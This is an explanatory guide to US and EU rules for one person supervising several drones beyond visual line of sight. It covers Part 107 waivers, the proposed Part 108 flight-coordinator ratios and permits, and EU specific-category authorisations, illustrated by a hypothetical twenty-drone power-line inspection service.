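# Human oversight of small drone swarms beyond visual line of sight: what regulators require and how to meet it

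## What a multi-drone flight beyond sight is, and what the human does in it

A drone flight is beyond visual line of sight, or BVLOS, when nobody responsible for the aircraft can see it with unaided eyes. The person in charge works from a screen that shows a map, status readings and sometimes a camera picture. Civil operators want these flights for work over long distances, such as inspecting power lines or delivering parcels. Software already does most of the flying, so one person can take charge of several aircraft at once. Aviation rules were originally written for one pilot in one aircraft, and regulators now have to decide what a person in charge of several drones must be able to see and do.

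Most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver to fly beyond sight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, proposed standing rules called Part 108 in August 2025. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final text had been in White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. Part 108 is therefore still a proposal, and its details may change.

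### Twenty drones on a rural power line

A power company might install twenty docking stations along a line that runs through farmland. Each is a weatherproof box that houses, charges and launches one 9 kg quadcopter (a drone with four rotors). On an inspection day, all twenty drones may fly at once, each photographing its own stretch of line from below 400 feet (about 120 metres). They exchange data over a mobile phone network with a distant control room, where one person sits, and nobody is at the docks.

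The company is the operator, which means it runs the flights and holds the approval. The person at the screen is the human supervisor, who watches the aircraft and can intervene, whatever title the law gives the job. The company is invented, but its work, utility inspection, is a typical low-altitude drone job according to the *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards.

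### One flight from plan to landing

People do most of their work before takeoff. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operator under Part 108 would need approval for the area it flies in. It would mark the boundaries and the takeoff and landing places, and estimate the number of flights a day. It would also have to ensure adequate communications coverage and write procedures for losing contact with an aircraft. On the day of the flight, someone checks the airspace notices and looks for new hazards, such as a crane beside the line. Planning software then turns a list of towers into a route for each quadcopter.

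Before launch, the route goes to a drone traffic management (UTM) service, which compares the planned flights of different operators so that two aircraft don't end up in the same place at the same time. The FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025) lists other help such data services can provide, including surveillance of nearby aircraft and warnings about terrain or dangerous weather. The power company could buy the service or run its own.

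Before launch, the software in the dock checks the battery, the motors, the position fix and the wind, and reports whether the aircraft is ready. The supervisor then releases the aircraft or holds it back. With twenty docks, the company might prefer to let the supervisor release the whole batch with one click, or to run launches on a timetable unless the supervisor stops them. Either option changes how much the supervisor can be expected to have checked.

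After takeoff, the autopilot steers the quadcopter along its route, and the supervisor monitors it through the command link, the data connection that carries instructions to the aircraft and its status back. ICAO's 2017 concept distinguishes links that are direct, or nearly as fast as direct, from satellite and slower ground networks that add appreciable delay. When there is a delay, the supervisor's map shows an earlier position of the aircraft, and over another company's network the delay may vary without warning. The quadcopter also broadcasts remote identification, a radio signal that lets police and others nearby find out which drone is overhead, but this does little to keep the drone away from a helicopter.

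Detect and avoid is the equipment and logic that find other aircraft and keep clear of them in place of a pilot's eyes. Suppose a light aircraft comes up the valley. If it broadcasts its position by ADS-B, a radio system that many crewed aircraft carry, a receiver can pick it up and the software can make the quadcopter descend or hold behind the line. The supervisor gets an alert, checks that the manoeuvre worked and decides whether the inspection should go on. An aircraft with no transmitter is much harder to detect, because finding it takes radar, cameras or some other sensor.

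The command link can also fail. ICAO defines a lost link as a loss of contact that leaves the remote pilot unable to manage the flight. The aircraft then has only its stored instructions to follow, which are to continue for a set time, return to the dock, or land at a place chosen in advance. The supervisor can warn other people and can know what the aircraft will do, provided the procedure has been written down and is shown on the screen.

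The quadcopter lands on its dock without help. Part 108 would require the operator to keep a record of the flight, including its path and the names of the people assigned to it, and to report events such as an unplanned landing or a loss of communication. Every flight would therefore have a named person on record, although that person may have done nothing after pressing the launch button. The FAA expects this to be normal. Its concept of operations describes many of the aircraft it envisions as highly automated and not needing constant pilot interaction.

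### Fleets, swarms and ratios

The company's twenty quadcopters are a fleet, which means one supervisor oversees several drones flying separate missions. If one drone returns with a weak battery, the others continue their own missions. A swarm is several drones that coordinate with one another and take commands as a group. A supervisor might order a swarm to search a field, and the software would divide the field among the drones and redivide it if one dropped out.

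Fleets and swarms need different oversight. In a fleet, the supervisor divides attention among aircraft that are each fairly predictable. In a swarm, one command reaches every aircraft, so one bad command can affect them all, and each aircraft's path is harder to predict because it depends on its neighbours. The distinction can be unclear. If the power company lets its software reassign a grounded quadcopter's towers to the aircraft on either side, it has added swarm behaviour to a fleet, perhaps without anyone thinking of it that way.

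Regulators mostly avoid the words "swarm" and "fleet" and write about "multiple aircraft" instead. In its fact sheet, the FAA says it will evaluate proposals to fly "multiple drones" case by case. The main international guidance, ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015), has no glossary entry for a swarm and refers only to operations in which one control station manages more than one aircraft at a time. This is probably because aviation law places duties on individual aircraft, each of which has its own registration and must give way under the same rules. The number of aircraft one person is responsible for is therefore a legal problem from the start, while how the aircraft coordinate is a matter for the technical review. When the FAA writes "fleet size", it means the scale of an operator's business, which helps determine what kind of approval the operator needs.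 That measure doesn't take into account how many people supervise the drones.

Staffing is usually written as 1:N, where one supervisor oversees N aircraft, or m:N, where m supervisors share N aircraft. The power company runs 1:20. If it grew to sixty quadcopters with three supervisors, it could run three separate desks at 1:20, or it could run 3:60, in which any of the three may pick up any aircraft. Sharing helps when one supervisor is stuck with a long problem, but two supervisors may each believe the other has taken an alert. ICAO's manual requires a safe and effective handover whenever control passes between stations, and states that only one station should control an aircraft at a time. With a single desk at 1:20, there is no second station to take control, but at 3:60 the software and procedures have to enforce the rule.

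### How closely the person is involved

If one quadcopter's camera picks up what may be a cracked insulator, a closer picture would show whether it is cracked. The company can design what happens in the next half-minute in quite different ways.

The company can make the aircraft hover until the supervisor approves the move. People often call this having a human in the loop. Approval takes time, and the hovering quadcopter uses up its battery while the supervisor deals with something else. Or the aircraft can begin to move closer while the supervisor watches and can stop it, which is known as human on the loop. The work does not wait for approval, but safety depends on the supervisor noticing a mistake early enough to intervene. The company can also decide before takeoff how close the aircraft may go and in what wind, and leave the supervisor out of the individual decisions. A person still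 exercises judgement, but does so days earlier when choosing the limits. If those limits are wrong, the supervisor on shift may never find out.

Under the proposed Part 108, the person overseeing a flight would give high-level commands through automation instead of controlling the aircraft directly, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) review of public comments. Industry groups and many operators objected that this in effect rules out traditional piloting. Their objection is strong for a single drone in an awkward spot, where a skilled pilot with a joystick may save an aircraft that the autopilot would lose. It is weaker when one person supervises twenty drones, because taking manual control of one means no longer supervising the other nineteen.

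The word "autonomous" causes confusion here because it can describe an aircraft or an operation. ICAO's manual defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight, and an autonomous operation as a period in which a remotely piloted aircraft flies without such intervention. The company's quadcopters spend nearly all their time in autonomous operation, but they are not autonomous aircraft because the supervisor can redirect them. That difference disappears while the command link is down. Designers should therefore describe the human role for each function rather than pick one label for the system, since the same flight may need approval for launch, monitoring along the route, and a preset response to a converging aircraft.

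### Article 8 and the pilot in command

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of modern civil aviation, forbids "pilotless aircraft" to fly over another state's territory without that state's special authorization. It also commits every state to ensure that pilotless flights in regions open to civil aircraft are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". Fiallos Pazmino (2019), in *Legal perspectives on the cross-border operations of unmanned aircraft systems*, traces the wording to a 1929 amendment of an earlier convention, which the Indian delegation proposed again in 1944 almost unchanged.

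Fiallos Pazmino writes that "pilotless" could mean either that no pilot takes part at all or that no pilot is on board. ICAO takes the second reading. It reasons in its manual that the treaty's drafters knew about remotely controlled aircraft, which already existed in the First World War, and the ICAO Assembly endorsed this reading in 2004. The company's quadcopters are therefore pilotless aircraft in the treaty's sense, however closely someone supervises them from a control room.

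ICAO's *Study of Legal Issues Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2015) concluded that a remote pilot is not a "pilot" under the treaty's article on licences, which covers only people who work on board. ICAO had already addressed that gap in 2012 with a separate standard that requires remote pilots to hold licences.

The authorization clause has no effect on flights along a power line inside one country, since ICAO leaves domestic flights to the national authority. The commitment to keep pilotless aircraft under control does affect the company, because states honour it through their national drone rules. The drafters did not define "controlled", and regulators are now, more or less, working out whether it covers one person watching twenty symbols on a map.

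Aviation traditionally secures control through the pilot in command, who is responsible for flying by the rules of the air and has final authority over the aircraft while in command. ICAO's manual applies this principle equally to pilots on board and remote pilots. The principle doesn't specify how many aircraft one pilot may command, but the manual foresees only one aircraft per control station at a time in airspace shared with other traffic, and it puts multi-aircraft control outside its scope. The 2017 concept also set the subject aside, while noting that operators were already pursuing it.

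ICAO's main concern here has been international flights rather than small drones. Its *Training and Education General Recommendations* describe the manual as focused on international flights under instrument rules, the kind that airliners make. A newer set of standards, which applies from 26 November 2026, also covers international operations, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO issues annex on safe and standardised RPAS operations*. Someone designing a 1:20 inspection service gets a principle from ICAO and must look to national law for the rest, including any limit of one aircraft per pilot and the exceptions to it.

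The US proposal would loosen the principle. The FAA's concept of operations describes moving some responsibility for safety "from humans to systems and from individuals to organizations". An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the operator's flights, and a flight coordinator would oversee aircraft in the air and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. The FAA would hold the operator liable for an unsafe outcome, though individuals would stay accountable for their own actions. The person in the power company's control room would be a flight coordinator, who could intervene but would not have the full legal responsibility of a pilot in command.

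### What the supervisor can no longer see

Final authority made sense for a pilot in a cockpit, who could hear a rough engine, feel turbulence and look out of the window. A drone pilot on the ground loses the sound and the feel but can still see the aircraft and the sky around it. The FAA's existing small-drone rules rely on that view, because they keep the old requirement that every pilot see and avoid other aircraft. Beyond line of sight, the supervisor loses the view too and knows only what the sensors measure, the link carries and the screen displays.

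With twenty aircraft, the supervisor also cannot watch each one continuously. Dividing every minute equally would give each quadcopter three seconds. A light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second and a quadcopter flying towards it at 10 would close a two-kilometre gap in about 33 seconds, so the whole encounter could happen while the supervisor was looking at the other nineteen. A thunderstorm or a mobile network failure could affect all twenty aircraft at once, when the supervisor would have the most to decide and possibly no way to send a command.

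Automation can fill much of this gap, but only for hazards it detects. CSIS notes that Part 108 would require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position only in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas, so the requirement would not cover a flight along a rural power line. Ryan reports that in some circumstances crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to the drone, which leaves a crop-spraying pilot to spot a 9 kg quadcopter against the ground. CSIS objects that population density is a poor guide to collision risk, since some thinly populated areas have frequent low-level traffic. This objection applies well to farmland. Unless the company fits sensors that the proposal would not require, its supervisor could have full authority to order the quadcopter out of the way but nothing on the screen to show that an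 aircraft was approaching.

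## Getting approval in the United States

The power company could not launch its twenty quadcopters under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, the ordinary US rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). Part 107 requires a pilot who can see the aircraft and allows that pilot only one aircraft at a time, so the company would have to ask the FAA to waive both requirements. The FAA intends Part 108 to replace such requests for flights beyond sight, but it missed the 7 December deadline for the final text. The company's oversight therefore has to satisfy the current rules, which make an individual pilot responsible. It should also be easy to adapt to the proposed rules, which would put most of the responsibility on the company.

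### What Part 107 requires of the pilot

Section 107.19 makes one person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for a flight and gives that person final authority over it. The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft so that it stays within the rules, and must make sure that it will pose no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft if control fails for any reason. For the quadcopters, this duty covers the lost-link routine, so the pilot needs to know before launch what stored instructions each aircraft will follow when nobody can send it a command.

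Section 107.31, the line-of-sight rule, requires the pilot to be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight with no visual aid other than glasses or contact lenses. The pilot must see it well enough to know where it is, which way it is heading and what else is in the sky. A camera image does not count. A visual observer may do the watching, but the pilot must still be able to see the aircraft, so the company could not meet the rule by posting observers along the line.

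Under section 107.35, nobody may act as remote pilot in command, handle the controls, or serve as a visual observer for more than one drone at the same time. Without a waiver, flying twenty quadcopters at once therefore requires twenty pilots.

### Two waivers, and one rule that stays

Sections 107.200 and 107.205 let the FAA waive some of these rules for a particular operation if it finds that the operation can be conducted safely under the waiver's terms. The waivable rules include 107.31 and 107.35 but not 107.19.

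Because of that omission, the person at the screen of a 1:20 service with both waivers could command all twenty quadcopters without seeing any of them, but would remain directly responsible for every flight. If three aircraft lost their links while a fourth was avoiding a helicopter, that person would still be the final authority over all four. A waiver can't transfer that responsibility or authority to the software or the employer.

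The two waivers also need different arguments. For 107.31, the company has to explain how it will know where each aircraft is, and how the aircraft will keep clear of others, without the pilot seeing it. For 107.35, it has to explain what replaces the pilot's undivided attention. The first argument can easily undermine the second. Suppose the plan for a light aircraft coming up the valley is that the pilot sees an alert and orders a descent. That may be convincing for one quadcopter, but for twenty it works only if the pilot is free. The company would do better to have the quadcopter descend by itself, and to argue its line-of-sight case on the assumption that the pilot is busy with another aircraft.

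Waivers also fit companies badly. DroneLife, a trade publication, explains that a waiver for company-wide operations had to be in one person's name and became that person's responsibility and liability. A control room that runs in shifts would depend on someone who is off duty for much of the flying. A company may also need many waivers. Pilot Institute, a drone training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator managing 20 separate ones to keep its inspections going, and the industry association AUVSI complains of a "patchwork" in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*.

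### What a granted ratio is worth as a precedent

Part 107 does not specify how many aircraft a waiver may allow. The FAA sets the number for each applicant and attaches conditions, without which the number means little. In the extreme case, a drone light show, one pilot may fly hundreds of aircraft under a waiver of 107.35, but they fly a pre-tested choreography in view of the crew, over ground closed off by the organisers. A power company could not use a light show as evidence that one person can supervise twenty inspection flights spread over a county.

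The FAA posts the Part 107 waivers it grants on its website and files exemptions in public dockets, so an applicant can look for closer matches. It should check whether the approved number counts aircraft in the air at once or only aircraft assigned to the pilot, and whether the operation used observers or ground radar to detect other aircraft. Flights that stay inside a fenced industrial site are a weaker precedent for a line across open farmland. The emergency conditions deserve the closest reading. If a waiver requires the pilot to land every other aircraft as soon as one has a fault, it permits a high ratio of aircraft to pilots only in normal operation.

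Delivery companies already have one pilot supervise several aircraft, but under different rules. Section 107.205 rules out a line-of-sight waiver for carrying other people's property for payment, so these companies hold air carrier certificates under Part 135, which also covers charter airlines, and operations specifications that set out what each carrier may do. In comments to the FAA on drone delivery, the California Attorney General (2026) describes pilots who oversee several automated flights at a time and take manual control if necessary. This is good evidence that the FAA accepts one-to-many supervision in principle. It is weaker evidence for a ratio of twenty to one, and it concerns pilots who can take manual control.

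Crop-spraying drones often weigh more than 55 pounds, which puts them outside Part 107. Their operators can fly under 49 USC 44807 (DroneXL, 2025), which lets the government judge case by case whether a drone can fly safely without the usual aircraft certification. Police forces and other public agencies can use certificates of authorization, which permit flights that the normal rules restrict. Pilot Institute reports that Part 108 is not intended to replace them.

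None of these other routes suits the power company. Each quadcopter weighs about 20 pounds and carries only the company's own camera, so Part 107 with two waivers is the obvious way to start. This route also avoids an approval process for the aircraft, because the FAA (2015), in the proposal that became Part 107, considered airworthiness certification unnecessary for small drones.

### Who would answer for the flights under Part 108

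The FAA (2025) published its proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, on 7 August 2025 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (volume 90, starting at page 38212). The first comment period ended on 6 October.

Under Part 108, the flight coordinator would sit at the screen, but the operations supervisor would be "directly responsible" for the safety and security of all the operator's flights and would have final authority over them, according to Pilot Institute. Section 107.19 uses nearly the same language for the person in charge of a particular flight, but the Part 108 supervisor would be a manager who need not be in the control room.

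Neither person would need a pilot certificate, so the operator would decide who is qualified, subject to some minimum requirements for training and experience. According to the FAA, the Transportation Security Administration would also require security assessments of both people, which may include a fingerprint-based criminal records check.

The power company should plan to fill both roles, even if it has only a permit. The FAA's fact sheet lists them under a heading about operators that hold certificates, the heavier of two kinds of approval, so a small operator with a permit may not need them. But Pilot Institute lists not needing an operations supervisor among the special concessions for recreational flyers, which suggests that other permit holders do need one.

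Under a Part 107 waiver, the company chooses how many aircraft to put on the screen, but the pilot answers for the result. Under Part 108, the organisation that sets the workload would also answer for it, an advantage that critics of the proposal tend to overlook. However, a flight coordinator would have only the authority the company granted, whereas a remote pilot in command who thinks twenty aircraft are too many in stormy weather can refuse and point to final authority under federal law. The company could address this by stating in its operations manual that the coordinator may hold launches or bring aircraft home without asking anyone, and that nobody may overrule the decision during the shift.

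### How many aircraft a coordinator could have

The proposal does not set a general number here either. It would limit the ratio in three places, and the power company would have to meet all three limits.

Section 108.210(b) would prohibit the operator from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage under normal and emergency conditions, as the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) summarises it in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*. The emergency requirement is the main limit on the number of aircraft. On a quiet morning, one person can probably manage twenty or even forty quadcopters photographing pylons, since there is little to do, but a mobile network failure that affects all twenty would be harder to manage. To operate at a ratio of 1:20, the company has to show that one person can cope with the worst event that could plausibly affect every aircraft at once, or that the aircraft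 would need no help from that person if it happened.

The manufacturer would set another limit. According to Pilot Institute, section 108.720 would require the maker's operating instructions to state the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinator. Suppose the maker of the quadcopters has tested its software with one person and twelve aircraft, and writes 1:12 in the manual. The power company would need two coordinators to fly all twenty, even if its own trials had gone perfectly at 1:20. Before buying the aircraft, the company should therefore ask what ratio the manufacturer intends to declare and what tests support it. A manufacturer has reasons to be cautious, because it does not know how good its customers' control rooms will be. It might declare a low number of aircraft per coordinator for all customers, or a higher number that applies only with its own control software and a particular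 type of dock.

According to its fact sheet, the FAA would then review the proposal to fly several aircraft case by case. Nilsson writes that FAA-approved standards would be the basis for judging what a coordinator can handle. If the FAA accepted a published industry standard that included a test method, an operator could run the test and know roughly whether it would meet the standard. Until such a standard exists, an applicant has to persuade an official with evidence it chooses itself, much like asking for a waiver.

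*Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Autonomy Global's commentary on the proposal's vocabulary, makes the related complaint that the FAA often promises "scalable" operations without defining the word. It asks whether "scalable" means flying 50 drones at once or covering a larger area with few new approvals. Its suggested definition includes the ability to increase the number of simultaneously controlled drones to at least 50. That would show industry what the FAA is aiming for, but it would not help much with the power company's application, because it doesn't specify how many people are watching the drones.

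Shared supervision needs extra care under these limits. If the company grew to sixty quadcopters and three coordinators, each coordinator would still supervise twenty on average. But if one coordinator were occupied with an emergency involving a single aircraft, the other two would have to supervise the remaining 59, about thirty each. Since the duty covers emergency conditions, the sensible reading is that the company must be able to justify thirty aircraft per coordinator. It could also reduce the number of aircraft in the air whenever a coordinator is occupied, and ask for approval on that basis.

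### Permit or certificate

Part 108 would offer a permit for smaller, lower-risk operations and a certificate for the rest. Every kind of permit except the one for flight tests would have a cap on the number of aircraft. Pilot Institute gives these limits:

| Permit | Most aircraft | Heaviest aircraft | Densest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
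| Civic interest, such as disaster response | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb | 2 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | 3 |

Inspecting and patrolling count as surveying, so the power company's twenty quadcopters would fit under a surveying permit's cap of 25 aircraft. But the cap applies to the operator, not to each coordinator, so a company with a permit for 25 aircraft might have approval for only five per coordinator.

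The company would also need to know which aircraft count toward a permit's limit. Nilsson refers to ten "active" aircraft when describing the agricultural permit. A power company with twenty docks might keep six spare quadcopters in a warehouse, and if those spares counted as active, the company would no longer qualify for a surveying permit.

The population categories could cause more trouble than the fleet cap. The proposal has five, based on a national population map. As Pilot Institute explains them, Category 1 covers areas more than a mile from any group of ten or more people. Category 2 begins within a mile of such a group, where operators could not rely on unlicensed radio links like those Wi-Fi uses. Category 3 begins within a mile of 25 people and would require an approved method of comparing flight plans with other drone operators. Category 4 begins within half a mile of 100 people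 and would require the operator to have a certificate.

Power lines that cross farmland generally end in populated areas. If the last dock stands by a substation at the edge of a town, a single stretch of line could make the operation ineligible for a permit. The company might inspect that stretch from a truck instead. To include it, or to expand to sixty aircraft, the company would apply for a certificate. The FAA says it would then conduct a thorough review and require a training programme and a safety management system, which is a documented way of finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Certificates often have no cap on the number of aircraft, according to Pilot Institute.

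A permit would last 24 months, and Pilot Institute says applicants would have to apply at least 120 days ahead. Section 108.205 of the proposal would allow "shielded" flights within 50 feet of structures such as power lines without additional FAA authorization, provided the owner agrees. Here the same company owns the lines and operates the drones. The FAA believes crewed aircraft seldom fly that close to wires, but helicopter crews who inspect power lines do.

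### Flying without a joystick

The proposal would also limit the coordinator to choosing high-level commands, which the automation would carry out. The FAA calls this simplified user interaction. The power company's screen might offer commands to hold, climb, return to the dock or land at a chosen place, but the coordinator could not steer the aircraft by hand. According to Pilot Institute, the aircraft would have to keep itself in stable flight in normal and abnormal conditions, including bad weather and equipment failure. If a gust pushed a quadcopter towards the wires, the software would have to recover it, and the coordinator could decide only what it should do afterwards.

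The FAA's main reason for dropping the pilot certificate is that it would license people for a skill the equipment gives them no chance to use. In a crewed aircraft, the FAA argues in the notice, the pilot controls the flight from the flight deck. As drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease", so a certificate is "not consistent with the envisioned UAS" (quoted by Pilot Institute and DroneXL).

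Several groups disagree, but they do not all want the same thing. In a comment to the FAA, which DroneXL (2025) reported in October, Pilot Institute compares flight coordinators to airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan and follow several flights from the ground without flying any of them, yet US law requires them to hold a certificate and complete 200 hours of approved training. Pilot Institute warns that without a standard test for coordinators, companies could set up minimal training programmes and produce poorly educated staff. It asks the FAA to require coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an added rating for autonomous flight beyond visual line of sight.

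The comparison with airline dispatchers considerably weakens the FAA's argument, because it shows that aviation already licenses people for judgement and knowledge rather than manual skill. The coordinator's job is in one way harder, since a dispatcher works with a captain on board who can notice what the dispatcher missed. But the comparison leaves out the size of the possible harm. A dispatcher's mistake can endanger two hundred passengers, while a 9 kg quadcopter over a wheat field carries nobody. That difference might justify a shorter course or a simpler test for the power company's staff, but it less clearly justifies having no independent test for someone who supervises a hundred delivery drones near a town.

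Other critics care more about control of the aircraft. Commenters argued that the proposal removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). A counter-proposal that DroneXL (2025) published in September would keep a separate path for simple, low-risk flights. The only required role would be a remote pilot in command, as in Part 107, who would control the flight and could use current Part 107 aircraft without new approval. The training company Drone U's *Part 108* takes a position in between. It recommends that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for degraded conditions, but it would have the FAA authorise organisations rather than create a new certificate for each pilot.

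A certificate and a manual mode are therefore separate demands. The Part 107 certificate requires a written knowledge test but no flight test, so it doesn't show that the holder can rescue a quadcopter by hand in gusty wind. If the FAA restored manual control because pilots are a safety backstop, it would also need a way to check that they can fly.

The counter-proposal makes sense for a contractor inspecting a roof with one drone. It offers little to the power company, whose supervisor could not steer one aircraft by hand without neglecting the other nineteen. The company could instead keep a second person on call to take over a single aircraft, if the final rule allows manual control at all. ICAO's principle that only one station should control an aircraft at a time would apply to that handover, and the company would have to practise it.

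An accident in Arizona suggests that when several aircraft are flying, the most important intervention is stopping all of them. According to a comment by the AOPA (2025), the association of private aircraft owners and pilots, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing over 50 pounds, reportedly hit the same crane boom in Tolleson within minutes of each other. The AOPA declines to speculate about the cause but sees signs of a systemic problem. Manual flying skill would have helped with the first drone only if somebody had seen the crane in time. Someone who understood what had happened to the first drone and had a button to stop every flight in the area might have been enough to prevent the second collision. A high-level command is sufficient for that, provided that the screen makes the first loss obvious and the coordinator knows that stopping everything is allowed.

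Organisations of crewed-aircraft pilots have broader objections. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that the AOPA and the airline pilots' union ALPA object to lighter training requirements for drone operators, among other things. TTD, a federation of 39 transport unions, endorsed ALPA's comments. The AOPA's comment concentrates on right of way and on detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position. These objections concern the coordinator indirectly, because the less the drones can detect for themselves, the more a company relies on a person who has no other way of seeing the traffic.

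### Operators who would lose freedom

AUVSI welcomed the proposal for standing rules, but some companies that already fly beyond visual line of sight find it tighter than the waivers they hold. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* argues that the draft would let one supervisor oversee a fleet in some cases, such as routine substation inspections with suitable automation, but would require one supervisor per drone in others, notably under the more restrictive permits. An operator whose waiver already allows several aircraft per pilot could then have to go back to one.

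This fits the FAA's statement that it would look at multi-drone proposals case by case, since an operator without that approval can't assume that more than one drone is allowed. How much this would hurt operators depends on whether the FAA accepts records of waiver flights as evidence. Two years of supervising fifteen quadcopters, with every alert and intervention logged, ought to count for more than a manufacturer's demonstration. DLA Piper reports that industry associations asked for a streamlined path that would recognise such records, because they found no clear mechanism in the proposal for moving from a waiver to Part 108.

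The approval of each flying area has also drawn objections. A coalition that includes the Drone Service Providers Alliance told the FAA that reviewing every area "effectively becomes another waiver system", in DLA Piper's account, and asked for criteria that operators could apply themselves. For the power company, the burden depends on how large an area may be. One approval for the whole line would be manageable, but needing one for each of its 20 docks would put it in the same position as the pipeline operator with its 20 waivers.

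Smaller operators worry about the cost of management systems and required staff, and all operators worry about where their drones are made. The proposal would accept only aircraft made in the United States or in a country that has a bilateral airworthiness agreement with it, and DLA Piper notes that no such agreement yet covers unmanned aircraft. Pilot Institute concludes that drones from DJI, the large Chinese manufacturer, would not qualify. If the power company began under a waiver with Chinese quadcopters, it might have to replace them all to continue under Part 108. Much of its evidence for 1:20 would then probably no longer apply, because the new aircraft would have different alerts and perhaps a different control station.

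### Where the rule stands

The FAA had still not issued the final Part 108 rule on the morning of 8 December 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the text was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Congress had given the FAA 16 months from the proposal to finish the rule. The FAA had already missed an earlier deadline under the same provision, when it released the proposal nearly 11 months late. According to DLA Piper, a presidential order had pointed to an earlier date for the final rule, around March or April 2026.

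AUVSI called on the government to publish the rule immediately. Its counsel, Scott Shtofman, said that operators had built their plans around the timetable Congress set, and asked for provisions to move waiver holders to the new rule. The AOPA wants the FAA to issue a supplemental proposal first, which would mean another round of comments. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* describe the rule as only a starting point for commercial scale.

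The FAA has not disclosed what it changed after the comments. The only public clue is that in January 2026 it reopened the comment period on right of way and on the devices that make aircraft electronically visible. According to the FAA, more than half of the roughly 3,100 earlier comments had discussed right of way. It did not ask for more comments on flight coordinators, ratios or simplified user interaction. Those parts may stay much as proposed, but the FAA can still revise them based on the comments it already has, so it would be risky for a company to order control-room equipment on the assumption that they won't change.

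In the meantime, the power company can apply for its two Part 107 waivers and staff the desk with certificated remote pilots, as the current rules require. These pilots would also satisfy a final rule that brought certificates back. The company's safety argument should not depend on manual control, in case the final rule removes it, and the company should get the manufacturer's intended ratio in writing. It should not count on keeping the waivers for long. Pilot Institute reports that the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flight beyond sight, and Nilsson writes that existing ones would remain valid only for a transition period, whose length the FAA has not yet set.

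## Getting approval in the European Union

In the European Union, the power company would apply to its national aviation authority for an authorisation to carry out the inspection flights. The general duties of pilots on such flights do not limit each pilot to one aircraft, as the American rules do, so the company would not need a waiver from such a limit. It would have to show in a risk assessment that one person can safely supervise twenty quadcopters. However, the usual assessment method is designed for a single aircraft, so the company and the authority would have to decide for themselves how to assess most of the risk of flying several at once.

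### Why the flights need permission

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) divides drone flights into three categories. Flights in the "open" category need no prior permission, but the pilot must keep the aircraft in sight unless it is following the pilot or an observer is helping. A flight that fails any of the open category's conditions normally belongs in the "specific" category, where the operator needs an authorisation. The "certified" category is for the highest-risk flights, such as those carrying passengers.

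The quadcopters weigh much less than the open category's limit of 25 kg and can stay below its ceiling of 120 metres, but they fall into the specific category because they fly beyond visual line of sight. The authority could move them into the certified category if it decided that only certifying the aircraft and the operator would control the risk, but that seems unlikely for 9 kg drones over farmland.

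Some operations in the specific category qualify for a shortcut called a standard scenario. The operator declares that it will follow a fixed set of conditions and may start once the authority confirms that the declaration is complete. The two scenarios are STS-01, for flights within sight, and STS-02, for flights beyond it. In both, the pilot must "operate only one unmanned aircraft at a time". Both also forbid handing an aircraft over to another control station, which rules out a shared 3:60 desk.

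STS-02 would not suit the company even if it flew only one quadcopter. The aircraft must stay within two kilometres of the pilot, or one kilometre without airspace observers, and the operator must control the ground below. The pilot must also see the launch and landing, which is impossible from a distant control room.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, also publishes predefined risk assessments, or PDRAs, for common types of operation. An operator that uses one still needs an authorisation, but much of the analysis is already done. Each PDRA has its own conditions, so the company should check whether its chosen PDRA limits a pilot to one aircraft before designing a service around it. An operation that fits neither shortcut needs a full risk assessment, according to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

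### What the pilot and the operator answer for

The regulation divides responsibility between the operator and the remote pilot. Under UAS.SPEC.050, the operator must write the procedures, train the staff, maintain the aircraft and designate a remote pilot for each flight. Under UAS.SPEC.060, the remote pilot must check before takeoff that the aircraft is in a safe condition and that the surroundings match the authorisation. In flight, the pilot must avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft and stop the flight if continuing could endanger anyone.

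The company could name the same person as remote pilot for all twenty flights. That person would then have all of a remote pilot's duties for each aircraft, including the pre-launch checks. If one click launches the whole batch, the operator's procedures should specify what the docks check and what happens when a reading is missing.

The operator's duties affect how many aircraft one person can supervise. Under UAS.SPEC.050, the control station must minimise the risk of pilot error and must not cause unreasonable fatigue. UAS.SPEC.060 forbids a pilot to work while unfit through fatigue. If supervising twenty aircraft exhausts the supervisor by mid-afternoon, the operator shares responsibility for the problem.

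The European Commission defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The company's supervisor can redirect any of the quadcopters, so the flights are not autonomous, however heavily automated, and the company still has to designate a remote pilot.

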